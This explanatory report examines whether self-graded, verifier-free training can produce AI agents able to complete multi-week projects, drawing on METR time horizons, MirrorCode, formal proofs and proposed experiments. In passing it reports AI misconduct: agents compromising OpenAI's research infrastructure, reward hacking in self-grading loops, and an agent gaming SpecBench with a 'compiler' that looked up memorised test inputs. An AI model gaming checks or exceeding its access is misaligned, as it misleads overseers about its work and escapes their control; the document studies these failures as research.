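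Both groups used the same model parameters, so the notes must explain the difference. When the researchers deleted every mention of the rock trick from one agent's files, its average fell from six towers to two, while its other scores held steady. Six agents had also found that a block flies much higher if the thrower is jumping, which the island's designers hadn't known. The agents learned this by trying things on the island and seeing what happened, not from the model's parameters.

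The same notes also preserved mistakes. One agent recorded that it couldn't stack blocks reliably by placing them and should throw them instead. Deleting this false belief made its towers taller. Another agent never noted how to jump onto platforms, and it never reached one in its 30 hours or in the tests. Two experienced agents built shorter towers than any fresh agent did. Without an outside grade to show that a note was wrong, an agent had little reason to recheck it.

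Curiosity also didn't reliably lead to useful knowledge. One agent drew a different figure on the ground in each of 25 consecutive sessions. The fresh copies had not practiced at all, so the comparison can't show whether free exploration teaches more than 30 hours of assigned exercises would.

An agent could explore a test copy of a company's accounting software in the same way before starting on the billing system, and might well find undocumented behaviour. Learning from the company's people this way would be less safe, because mistakes could be harder to undo than on the island, where an agent that threw its ring into the sea had it back within the hour.

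## What agents have delivered over days and weeks

Agents have already produced work that would take a person several weeks. The clearest examples are computer programs and mathematical proofs, which software can check exactly. For work that is harder to check, the best data come from much shorter tasks, and agents still fail more than half of those that would take a person only a few hours.

### Rebuilding whole programs

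Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, a benchmark developed with METR, tests whether an agent can rebuild an existing program from scratch. The 25 target programs include Unix utilities, interpreters and cryptographic tools. The agent gets the documentation, some example tests and a copy of the program that it can run on any input but not inspect. It can't see the original source code or use the internet.

Each program has hundreds to thousands of tests, and the agent's version passes a test only if its output exactly matches the original's. The agent can run the visible tests at any time, but 34% of tests on average are hidden, so a version that only stored the answers to the visible tests would fail the hidden ones. Scoring happens in a separate environment without the original program, so an agent can't submit a thin wrapper around it. When the designers explicitly told agents to cheat, none succeeded.

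Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands, in 14 hours for $251. The earlier estimate of training costs is based on this rebuild. Epoch AI estimates that the same work would take an engineer 2 to 17 weeks.

The best versions of gotree passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests, failing only one unusual case in a command for editing dates. Most customers would accept that, but the benchmark counts a program as solved only if it passes every test.

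The benchmark's 19-day run is weaker evidence. Epoch AI mentions it to show how large a budget the agents get, and a long run doesn't necessarily produce a finished program. According to Epoch AI, the current leaderboard limits each attempt to seven days and 10 billion tokens, so a 19-day run would no longer be allowed. Models attempt the 15 medium and large programs in two programming languages, usually Go and the much less common Ada, and get three attempts at each of the 30 resulting tasks. No model has fully solved the benchmark.

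Memorisation may have helped, because the targets are open-source programs and the models have probably seen the original code in training. But agents rebuilt several programs that showed no sign of memorisation in a screening test, and failed to rebuild some that did. Epoch AI concludes that memorisation doesn't explain most of the results but can't rule out that it contributed.

For the billing project, the more important limitation of MirrorCode is that the agent can query the original program as often as it likes and get an immediate, exact answer every time. Nobody has to maintain the new code afterwards, either. MirrorCode is good evidence that an agent can organise several weeks' worth of programming, but it doesn't test whether the agent can work out what a customer wants.

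### Proofs that a computer can check

In September 2026, Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. Dozens of agents working under one researcher wrote it in 11 days, as the company reports in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (2026).

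In October, Axiom Math announced a computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the building blocks of a large family of algebraic structures. The human proof runs to about 15,000 pages. According to Axiom Math's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), dozens of agents directed by its staff finished the computer-checked version in 24 days.

The running times understate the work, because many agents worked in parallel. Two dozen agents working continuously for 11 days would amount to 264 agent-days. Human hours are also a poor guide to how long any one agent had to stay on task, because a large proof divides into smaller results, each with an exact statement, and different agents can prove many of them separately. By METR's definition, some of this work is a large collection of shorter tasks. But the results still have to fit together, and an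 awkward early definition can complicate hundreds of later proofs.

The proof checker also greatly reduces the risk of run drift. It rejects false steps as soon as an agent submits them, so agents can't unknowingly build on them later.

Both projects started from proofs that mathematicians had already published, so people had settled what to prove and, in outline, how to prove it. In at least the second project, the agents did more than translate the proofs, as their work also exposed errors, most of them minor.

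### How far METR's time horizons reach

Kinniment and colleagues report in METR's November update that public models have 50% time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The figure was about an hour in March 2025. They estimate that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months.

A 27-hour horizon is about a third of the 80 hours that make a task multi-week. To estimate how often such a model would complete an 80-hour task, take the constant risk of failure that Ord first proposed. If H is the model's 50% horizon, its chance of completing a task of t hours is

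p(t) = 2^(−t/H)

By this formula, a model with a 50% horizon of 27 hours would succeed on an 80-hour task about 13% of the time. To succeed 80% of the time, it would need a 50% horizon of about 249 hours.

METR fits a different curve, a logistic one. With task length on a logarithmic scale, it can be written as

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/H)^β)

where β controls how steeply success falls. If the 80% horizon is a fifth of the 50% horizon, as it roughly was in Kwa and colleagues' data, β is about 0.86. The same 27-hour model would then complete 28% of 80-hour tasks. It would also need a horizon of 400 hours, not 249, to complete 80% of them. This curve falls more slowly on very long tasks, but it also makes high reliability harder to reach.

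If the 3.6-month doubling time continued, the 50% horizon would reach 80 hours in less than six months, 249 hours in about a year and 400 hours in about 14 months. These projections are for self-contained tasks with exact checks, and the billing project is not that kind of task.

The 27-hour starting point is also uncertain. In METR's task collection from January 2026, people had been timed on only 5 of the 31 tasks estimated to take eight hours or more, and METR relied on estimates for the rest. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) tested how uncertainty about human times affects the results. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a plausible systematic error could make the horizons themselves 2.3 times too high or too low. That error would put the 27-hour horizon anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. If the risk of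 failure is constant for each hour of a task, the chance of success on an 80-hour task would then be between 1% and 41%.

Projects can differ widely in their chance of success even when the overall rate is 13% or 28%. METR reports that GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded at roughly a third of tasks near that length, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. If long projects follow this pattern, an agent would always fail at some of them. A company would gain nothing by rerunning the agent on those projects, and they would be just as useless for self-play.

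### Research tasks inside OpenAI and Google

The figures from everyday work are much lower. From March to October 2026, the estimated success rate of OpenAI's agents rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. If METR's curve applied directly, a model with a 27-hour horizon would complete about 87% of three-hour tasks.

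Much of this gap could come from differences in how well people know the code. OpenAI's hours are for its own researchers, who know the company's code, while METR's are for newcomers, who took 5 to 18 times as long as METR's own staff in Kwa and colleagues' comparison. The table shows the results if one hour of an OpenAI researcher's time equals ten hours on METR's scale, using the logistic curve above and the middle of each range of task lengths.

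| | 3-hour tasks | 6-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction from a 27-hour horizon | 87% | 79% |
| Same prediction, with task lengths multiplied by ten | 48% | 33% |
| OpenAI's agents in October 2026 | 46% | 35% |

The fit is surprisingly close, but it rests on two data points and a conversion factor chosen from a wide range. OpenAI's agents also may not be the model with the 27-hour horizon. If the conversion is roughly right, the two sets of results may be compatible, and context accounts for much of the difference. A project that takes an insider 80 hours would then count as 800 hours on METR's scale, and the agent would complete about one in twenty such projects.

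Ramez Naam, a technology writer, thinks the gap is too large for this explanation. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, he estimates that the length of task agents complete 80% of the time is about 9 minutes for Google's internal work and 16 minutes for OpenAI's. Forecasts based on METR's horizons and a general index of model ability were 41 and 33 times higher. Dividing the forecasts by ten to account for context still leaves them three or four times too high.

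Naam has already raised his figure for OpenAI to allow for tasks that researchers described ambiguously or that had no solution, and for faults in the agents' tools. He says the uncertainty in these adjustments doesn't change his conclusions much, but the adjustments matter a great deal at the 80% level. If 15% of requests fail for reasons unrelated to their length, the agent has to complete 94% of the remaining tasks to reach 80% overall, and it can do that only on very short ones. A few unclear requests could therefore reduce the 80% horizon to minutes while barely affecting the agent's results on half-day tasks.

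He also argues that progress in real work is much slower than the forecasts imply, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew slowly between June and October. But on longer tasks, if the curve is shaped like METR's, the rise from 23% to 46% implies that the horizon doubles about every four months, and the rise from 13% to 35% implies that it doubles about every 3.3 months. Both are close to METR's 3.6 months. If the risk of failure is constant, the same increases imply a doubling time of more than seven months. Two points in time aren't enough to tell which curve is right, and OpenAI warns that some of the improvement may come from researchers changing which tasks they delegate.

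The human contribution is also easy to miss in these rates. In the six months before OpenAI's earlier report, from September, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. That report used an AI classifier to judge success and left out tasks whose outcome was unclear. Researchers also still choose what to work on. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026) reports that staff credited people with every main idea they named for GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, some researchers said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One said his idea started to work well only after Codex suggested a change.

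### Work for clients and colleagues

A model, like a billing system, has to satisfy the people who use it, so benchmarks of such work usually test whether a client or colleague would accept the result. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) collected 240 projects that freelancers had completed in fields such as architecture, animation and product design. In the first results, the best agent did 2.5% of them to an acceptable standard. This figure is useful mainly as a baseline, because agents have improved so much since October 2025.

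More recently, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six current models tasks from the everyday work of Epoch AI, a research organisation. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. The six included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which had the two highest scores on Epoch AI's general index of ability. A high score on tests with known answers evidently didn't guarantee work that colleagues would accept.

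Other professional benchmarks show steady progress, but results are often reported only relative to another model. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 percentage points higher than its predecessor on OpenAI's own set of longer projects in consulting, finance and design. On a legal benchmark where a serious factual error reduces the score to zero, Astra passed more than twice as often as Fable 5.2. Neither comparison measures how many of the projects a client could have used.

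OpenAI's result on a benchmark of questions about figures in real spreadsheets and reports is more informative about reliability. Astra answered 62.5% of the questions correctly in all five attempts and got the rest wrong at least once, which would matter to a company that needs a correct number the first time. These questions have definite answers, unlike most of an investment memo.

Part of the gap between benchmark scores and accepted work comes from the grading method. METR found that agents' performance drops substantially when graders judge the work as a whole instead of running automatic tests. Code can pass every test and still be hard to maintain or lack the documentation the next developer needs. METR also found that agents succeed less often on messier tasks.

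Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that METR's tasks are too artificial to reveal much about real jobs. The argument rests partly on METR's own list of differences between the two. The tasks are scored automatically and involve no other agents, few require economical use of a limited resource, and few have severe consequences for a mistake. The billing project differs in nearly all of these ways. The agent must deal with a bookkeeper and stay within a budget, and a wrong invoice can lose the company a customer. Witkin goes too far in concluding that METR's time horizons reveal almost nothing, since the agents that gained most on METR's tasks can also do more inside OpenAI. But work that passes a test can still fail to satisfy a customer, and nobody has measured this gap for projects that take several weeks.

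### Does success follow checkability?

So far, agents seem to succeed at long tasks with exact checks and struggle when people have to judge the result. Consistent with this, Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three measures that mostly cover programming and mathematics, where software can easily verify answers. It cautions that progress in other fields may not have sped up.

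OpenAI's breakdown by kind of work only partly fits the pattern. The table combines figures from OpenAI with others reported in TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* and the Russian technology site iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). The categories may overlap, because communication, analysis and research infrastructure are broader than the others.

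| Kind of work | Estimated success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code for inference and serving | 25% |

Ease of checking alone does not explain how these kinds of work rank for success. Code for inference and serving, which runs finished models for their users, ranks last even though it is among the easiest work here to check, because it either runs or fails and engineers can measure its speed. Communication is hard to check but ranks near the top.

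Task length may explain some of this, since a reply to a colleague can take minutes while code for serving a model may take days. Grading could also matter, because an automatic grader can detect a crashed program but may miss a misleading sentence in a status update. The success rate for communication could therefore be too high. TechRadar notes that work that looks complete can contain mistakes that people have to correct.

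A better explanation may be that MirrorCode and the formal proofs have two other advantages besides an exact check. The goal is fully specified at the start, and the agent can try things any number of times without doing damage. Serving code has a check but often lacks these other advantages. It has to work with private systems whose quirks the agent doesn't know, and a test on thousands of processors is expensive. The billing project similarly has unwritten discounts that the agent doesn't know about.

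The tasks a model was trained on probably matter as well. Epoch AI found no comparable acceleration on one programming benchmark where models work without outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that labs haven't focused recent reinforcement learning on working without tools, although the data from before reasoning models cover only about a year. A checkable task is easy to train on, but a model improves at it only if someone trains the model on similar tasks.

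### What trained these agents

Leading labs publish little about how they train their best models, so outsiders can't trace the rebuilt toolkit or the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem to a particular method. The public evidence mostly points to reinforcement learning with outside checks. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), Newsroom America's account of MIT Technology Review's reporting, attributes the gains in coding and mathematics to reinforcement learning on problems with automatic checks.

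In July 2026, after agents compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down the service that supplies isolated software environments for training. OpenAI reports that the computing power going into reinforcement learning then fell sharply, so a good part of that training must have taken place in working software. This doesn't show how OpenAI scored the attempts, because a model judge can also grade work done in such an environment.

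*ProgramGym* (2026) provides environments for training agents to reproduce programs, the kind of task that MirrorCode measures. Later gains on MirrorCode may therefore come partly from direct practice with a verifier. If so, those gains would be weaker evidence that skills from other work carry over, a possibility that AREX-2 raised.

No public account credits verifier-free self-play for any of the results in this section. It could still have contributed, because a lab might train a model partly on its own judgment without announcing it. But the experiments that isolate verifier-free training, such as R-Zero and G-Zero, used small models and tasks that take minutes. So the fact that some agents can do weeks of programming is not evidence that verifier-free self-play produced them.

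To run the self-play loop on long projects themselves, current models would have to act as the proposer and build environments in which a solver can practise. OpenAI's agents succeed at building environments for training and evaluation only 29% of the time, one of the lowest rates in the company's breakdown. Patel hopes models will soon do this work well.

METR tested something close to the proposer's job by asking models to design new evaluations of AI systems. Its staff found none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America. But METR describes newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as borderline above the bar, while those from a year earlier were clearly below it. In a test of the judge's job, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

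A solver's practice projects don't have to be as original as an evaluation that METR would use. A proposer could also build ten environments and keep three, which would make a 29% success rate tolerable if computing power were cheap. But this requires a way to tell which three to keep. OpenAI's researchers can tell by trying the environments in their own work, whereas a loop without a verifier would have to rely on the judgment of the model that built them.

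## Which observations would tell the two views apart

An observation helps to settle a dispute if one side would expect it much more strongly than the other. Proponents expect self-play without verifiers to produce agents that can complete multi-week projects, and sceptics expect it to stall well before that. For any result E, Bayes' rule gives

odds after E = odds before E × P(E if proponents are right) / P(E if sceptics are right)

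A result that proponents are less sure of getting can be much better evidence for their view if sceptics hardly expect it at all. Suppose, with invented probabilities, that a reader starts with even odds. A result with a probability of 0.9 on the proponents' view and 0.7 on the sceptics' raises the reader's belief in the proponents' view from 50% to only 56%. A result with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.05 raises it from 50% to 92%. It would take about ten independent results of the first kind to match one of the second.

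### Evidence that fits both views

Rising time horizons resemble the 0.9 and 0.7 case. Sceptics about self-grading also expect horizons to rise, because METR measures them on tasks with exact checks and labs can train on similar tasks. *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, April 2026) extends METR's trend to 40-hour tasks in 2027 and 160-hour tasks in 2028. METR's later figures are ahead of that schedule. But the forecast doesn't depend on how labs train their models, so if it comes true, that will be weak evidence for either view.

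Long formal proofs don't help tell the two views apart either, because a proof checker tested every step. Proofs, rebuilt programs and rising task horizons are not three independent results, because reinforcement learning with outside checks could explain all of them.

Sceptics also accept that small models can gain from self-grading on short answers. He et al. trained a 7-billion-parameter maths model on majority votes among its own answers to the 30 problems of a competition. After training, 68.1% of its single attempts at those problems were correct, compared with 50.8% for the original model's majority vote over 1,024 attempts. They still predict that all rewards based on votes or confidence will eventually make a model worse, whatever the settings.

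That is the sceptics' firmest prediction, and a long enough run could refute it. Proponents have been vaguer. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao and colleagues call their approach a promising step towards models that reach superhuman reasoning on their own, but they give no date or task length, and their system has a verifier. A forecast about verifier-free training would need a measurable claim, such as that outside grades will still be rising after a stated number of rounds.

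### Many more rounds of self-play

The simplest test is to run a self-graded loop for far more than ten rounds and have an outside source grade the model after each one. Proponents expect the outside grades to keep rising. Sceptics expect them to peak and fall while the loop's own scores stay high.

The run's length should be measured in training updates as well as rounds. J-Zero was still improving after ten rounds, but its solver had received only 150 updates. He et al. trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on majority votes. At first it performed about as well as one trained on true answers, but even with the most stable settings they could find, it collapsed after about 1,000 updates. J-Zero would need about 67 rounds to reach 1,000 updates. Its reward is different, so it might not fail at the same point, but ten rounds are too few to tell.

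Most of the longer runs so far support the sceptics' view. Wang and colleagues ran six methods for 15 rounds, and the performance of all six eventually declined. In their basic loop, the share of problems that the model solved at least once in eight attempts fell from a peak of 75.4% to 55.6%, so the model was losing the ability to solve some problems, not just solving them less consistently. Yu and colleagues report that a 7-billion-parameter maths model gained 5.3 points in three rounds of self-training and little or nothing after that. In *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* (2026), a method that learns by imitation levelled off after the third of six rounds.

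But one of the six methods that declined was Absolute Zero, which uses Python to mark its answers. A decline in a self-graded loop is weak evidence against self-grading unless a matching loop with a checker does better. The test has to run both loops with the same starting model, tasks and computing power. If the self-graded loop did as well as the checked one for 100 rounds, sceptics would have trouble explaining the result.

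The loops also need a steady supply of new problems, but He et al. found that training on 512 or more problems led to reward hacking, while training on 32 or 128 stayed stable for 600 updates. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) offers an explanation. Some of a model's parameters affect its answers to every problem in the same way, for example by favouring a particular number. Every problem changes these shared parameters, so their drift doesn't slow as problems are added. Parameters that affect only one problem get a smaller share of the training, so the model takes longer to settle on separate answers. With enough problems, the shared drift outpaces this separation, and the model gives the same answer to everything. This collapse disappeared when Ding removed the shared direction from a small language model and returned when he restored it.

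Stopping training at the first sign of trouble could also mislead. In an experiment by He et al., models checked their own solutions to a puzzle in which they combine given numbers to reach a target. The rewards became less accurate at around update 200, as the models tried to exploit their own checking, and then recovered. True performance rose throughout. Checking a solution to this puzzle takes one line of arithmetic, so the same recovery might not happen with a billing manual, where checking is harder.

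### Self-assigned grades on longer tasks

Another test would have an agent grade its own finished work on tasks that would take a person one, four, twelve and forty hours, while outside experts grade the same work on the same scale. If self-play produces a reliable judge, the gap between the two grades should stay small as tasks get longer. Sceptics expect the gap to widen, and to widen further with more self-graded training.

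No published study has made this measurement, and most benchmarks lack the human times it requires. *The Horizon Gap* checked about fifteen well-known agent benchmarks and found that only GAIA reports human completion times for each difficulty level. A large lab should be able to afford to collect these times. Lee reports that METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so timing one person on a 40-hour task would cost about $2,000. He expects METR to have more trouble recruiting for tasks that take several weeks, because many programmers would have to quit their jobs to take part.

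*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) reports the nearest existing measurement. Coding agents were given 30 programs to build, from a 1,500-line data parser to a 110,000-line operating system kernel. The agents could see tests of individual features, while hidden tests used the same features in combination. For a database, a visible test might join two tables, and a hidden one might also group the results and then filter the groups. The specification required all of this, so a program that met it should pass both sets of tests.

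Almost every agent passed nearly all the visible tests, but many failed the hidden ones. In the worst tenth of runs, the gap between the two scores grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the size of the program. If program size rose in proportion to human hours, going from one hour to forty would widen that gap by

27 × log₁₀(40) ≈ 43 points

That is only a rough guide, since size explained about a fifth of the variation. The gap also includes both deliberate cheating and honest failures to make the parts work together. One agent cheated by writing a 2,900-line "compiler" that looked up memorised test inputs in a table. Proponents can point out that stronger models had smaller gaps, although none had a gap of zero. People wrote the visible tests, so the experiment doesn't show how inaccurate an agent's own grades would become.

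Two other benchmarks show how quickly outside grades can fall as tasks get longer. In *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), which tests computer use, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20% to 24% of tasks that would take a person less than 45 minutes and none that would take more than 163 minutes. When *SkillHorizon* (2026) made its tasks about sixteen times larger, the share of goals that agents completed fell from 90.4% to 46.8%. Agents more often submitted a final answer with a lot of work left to do, even though they could have made more tool calls. An agent that judged its own work accurately would have given these attempts low grades, but neither benchmark had agents grade their own work.

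### One model trained four ways

A controlled comparison could separate the effect of self-made tasks from that of self-grading. A lab would train four copies of one model with the same computing power and then measure their time horizons:

- on human-made tasks, with a checker
- on self-made tasks, with a checker
- on self-made tasks that pass a task gate, with the model's own grades
- on self-made tasks without a gate, with the model's own grades

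Proponents expect the gated, self-graded copy to come close to both checked copies. Sceptics expect it to fall behind, especially on long tasks. On the middle view, the copy with self-made tasks and a checker should match the one with human-made tasks, and both should beat the self-graded copies.

Researchers have compared some of these conditions on short tasks. Training on Explorer-Zero's self-made tasks, with a checker, came within three points of training on human-made tasks. *SCALECUA* (2026) trained a computer-use agent with added self-made tasks, which raised its score from 64.6% to 68.7%. The system generated more than 24,000 tasks and kept nearly 3,000, and its automatic checks agreed with an expert in 82.5% of cases. Both results support the middle view. Pu and colleagues found that a gated model did almost as well with its own grades as with Python's, but collapsed without the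 gate.

Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, help explain when self-grading can match a checker. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model twice on the same problems, once with true answers and once with majority votes, and studied the updates of five models in detail. Each update combines the changes from a batch of problems. A problem's own contribution typically accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that problem, so one wrong answer does little harm. The total harm depends on whether the wrong answers all push the model in the same direction.

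If the errors are unrelated, their combined effect grows with the square root of the batch size, while the useful signal in a large batch grows in proportion to it. Four times as many problems therefore halve the relative error. When each reward is randomly reversed with probability ε, the average update becomes

(1 − 2ε) × the correct update

When 30% of rewards are reversed at random, the update shrinks to 40% of its usual size but still points in the right direction. Wilson and colleagues found that errors in majority votes behaved much like random ones. But when they reversed the same share of rewards by a common rule, penalising the longest correct answers and rewarding the shortest wrong ones, the update no longer pointed in the right direction.

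The finding supports the proponents on short maths answers. But a judge of billing manuals is likely to repeat a mistake, such as overrating length, across many of them, and a bigger batch won't cancel that out. A learned reward model, the closest thing in the study to such a judge, did measurably worse than true answers. The model trained on true answers also ended ahead of the one trained on votes, even though the two kinds of update had pointed the same way at every stage the researchers checked.

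No published study has trained all four copies and compared their time horizons. The differences would have to be large to show up, because horizon estimates are imprecise. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, for example, ranged from 5 to 66 hours. Giving all four copies the same tasks would help, since an unusually easy or hard task would affect them all.

### Exact scores and expert judgment across releases

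If self-play teaches models to judge qualities that tests miss, newer models should do better on those qualities too. Researchers could give each major release the same kinds of project, run exact tests on the results, and ask experts whether they would accept the work. Proponents expect acceptance rates to catch up with test scores over time, while sceptics expect them to lag because they think training mainly improves what a checker can measure.

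Subtracting the acceptance rate from the test score would be misleading. Suppose test scores rise from 80% to 98% while acceptance rises from 30% to 50%. The gap shrinks from 50 points to 48, partly because test scores can't go above 100%. A better measure is how often experts accept projects that pass every test. For the billing system, this would measure how often a program with correct arithmetic also came with a manual that the next developer could use.

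METR's finding that agents do worse when graders judge the work as a whole is a starting point, but there is no consistent series of such measurements across model releases. Lee expects the gap between what researchers can measure and what they care about to grow, partly because people also struggle to judge human workers on long projects with changing goals.

Even if the gap clearly narrowed, that would be weaker evidence than the four-way comparison, because labs also train models on human preferences, which could improve a manual without any self-play. A gap that stayed wide would be more informative if a lab had said publicly that it relied heavily on self-graded training.

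### Blind acceptance by the people who ordered the work

The most relevant test would involve real customers, because the question is about work that someone can use. Sixty companies might each order a project of about three weeks, with half the projects randomly assigned to human developers and half to an agent. Each company would use the result for a month and then accept or reject it without knowing who had made it.

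With 30 projects in each group, the trial could probably detect a difference between acceptance rates of 80% and 50%, but not between 80% and 70%. At $50 an hour, paying people to do 30 projects of 120 hours each would cost $180,000. To keep customers from knowing whether a person or the agent did the work, everyone would have to communicate in writing, and the organisers would have to delay delivering work that the agent finished in two days.

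High acceptance would show that an agent can do multi-week work, but not that self-play taught it to. To test whether it did, a third group of companies could receive work from the same model trained without the self-graded stage. Proponents expect that stage to raise acceptance towards the rate for human work. Sceptics expect it to raise the scores the model gives its own work without raising customers' acceptance of it.

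Acceptance is also a stricter standard than partial credit, since a company can't send invoices from a half-finished billing system. In OSWorld 2.0, strong agents scored 41% to 54% with partial credit but fully completed only 8% to 20% of the tasks.

Nobody has published a trial like this. The Remote Labor Index and Epoch AI's test of everyday work both had people judge whether the results were good enough, but neither compared agents with and without self-graded training on projects lasting several weeks.

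### Collapse in larger models

Existing experiments mostly use small models, and proponents can argue that larger ones will judge their own work well enough to avoid collapse. To test this, researchers could train models of several sizes from one family on the same tasks and record when each model's outside grades peak. Proponents expect the peak to come later in larger models, or not at all. Sceptics expect it to come no later, and perhaps earlier, because a more capable solver can find a judge's weaknesses faster.

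The evidence is mixed, with more of it on the sceptics' side:

- He and colleagues found that a 1.7-billion-parameter model stayed stable much longer than a 4-billion one, and that a 3-billion model outlasted an 8-billion one by about 40 updates. Newer generations lasted longer than older ones.
- In *Dr. Zero* (2026), which trains search agents, a 3-billion-parameter model was still improving after the second round, while the average score of a 7-billion one slipped from 0.372 to 0.360.
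- R-Zero showed the opposite pattern, since its smallest model peaked first.
- *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained models against a weak judge and graded them with a panel of other judges. The panel's scores peaked at update 250 for the 7-billion-parameter model, 200 for the 14-billion one and 400 for the 32-billion one. Credit that the panel rejected grew at a similar rate at every size.

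Reward hacking can also become more common as models get larger. In one coding environment, *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) reports that its measure of hacking rose from 0.48 at 7 billion parameters to 0.65 at 14 billion. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) found that rewarding a model for agreeing with itself reduced reward hacking in 58% of runs with models of 7 to 20 billion parameters. It did so in none of the ten runs at 70 billion, where hacking rose by 23 points on average. However, the same training reduced a broader kind of misbehaviour in all ten of those runs.

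Ding's theory suggests that confidence matters more than size. In its simplest version, each problem has two possible answers and the model votes three times. If p is the probability of one answer, the average push towards that answer is

F = p(1 − p)(2p − 1)

The push is zero at p = 0.5 and strongest at about p = 0.79. Until p reaches that point, a small shared nudge makes the push stronger, so the shared drift feeds itself. Collapse becomes likely when the number of problems exceeds roughly

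N = ln(1/δ) / (λ² ln(F* / F₀))

where δ is the size of the initial random nudge, λ is how strongly the shared parameters affect each problem, F* is the maximum push and F₀ is the push at the model's starting confidence. If the model starts with 70% confidence in its favoured answers instead of 60%, it can train on about five times as many problems before collapse. If it starts above 79%, the simple model never collapses.

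A larger model that is more confident on the same problems should therefore train longer before collapsing. But in self-play, the proposer looks for new problems on which the solver is undecided, so a stronger solver gets harder problems. If the theory applies to self-play, greater size may protect a model from collapse on a fixed set of problems but not in self-play. The theory isn't yet reliable enough to settle this, because its predictions for a small language model underestimated how often training collapsed. A good test would include both a fixed set of problems and a proposer that generates new ones during training, and would report each model's starting confidence and accuracy.

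### The six tests side by side

| Test | Proponents expect | Sceptics expect | Results so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside grades over 100 rounds, with and without a checker | The self-graded loop keeps up | It peaks and falls behind | Most loops peak early; J-Zero was still improving at ten rounds |
| Gap between self-assigned and outside grades, from one hour to forty | Stays small | Widens with length | Not measured; visible and hidden test scores diverge in larger programs |
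| One model trained four ways | Gated self-grading comes close to a checker | It falls behind, especially on long tasks | Partial comparisons on short tasks |
| Expert acceptance of work that passes every test, across releases | Rises steadily | Changes little | No consistent series |
| Blind acceptance of multi-week work | Self-graded training raises it towards the human rate | Self-graded training adds little or nothing | Not run |
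| Timing of collapse by model size | Later in larger models | No later, perhaps earlier | Mixed, in models of up to 32 billion parameters |

### What could distort the results

If a model has seen the test tasks or their solutions in training, which is called contamination, its outside grade can partly reflect memory rather than skill. In the four-way comparison, all the copies start from the same model, so contamination from its earlier training should affect them about equally. Comparisons across releases are more exposed to contamination, because a newer model may have read solutions published since the previous release. Fresh, private projects would avoid this, but the testers would have to keep replacing them.

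Undisclosed human data could make self-play look more independent than it is. Google DeepMind was unusually open about such data in its report on *SIMA 2* (2025), an agent for virtual worlds. The agent's reinforcement learning used tasks with automatic checks, and most of those tasks came from paid participants who explored the games and suggested things to do. A lab that left out these details might describe similar training as self-improvement.

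Labs disclose even less about self-grading. He et al. cite DeepSeekMath-V2, a mathematics model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, as an example of training on rewards from a model's own verification. That disclosure is useful, but a fair test would also require knowing which human-marked examples had shaped the model's grading. Outside assessors working inside a lab, as Apollo Research has agreed to do at OpenAI, could check this if they had access to the full training records.

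Users can also distort the results by changing which tasks they delegate. Suppose an agent completes 60% of easy tasks and 20% of hard ones (again, invented figures). If users delegate equal numbers of each, it succeeds 40% of the time. If they learn its limits and make 80% of the tasks easy, its success rate rises to 52% although the agent hasn't improved. Users may also trust a better agent with harder work, which can hide a real improvement in the average. OpenAI has warned that such shifts may affect its own figures. Researchers can prevent both problems by choosing the projects before anyone knows which model will do them and by counting every project in the results, including those a user would rather have taken back.
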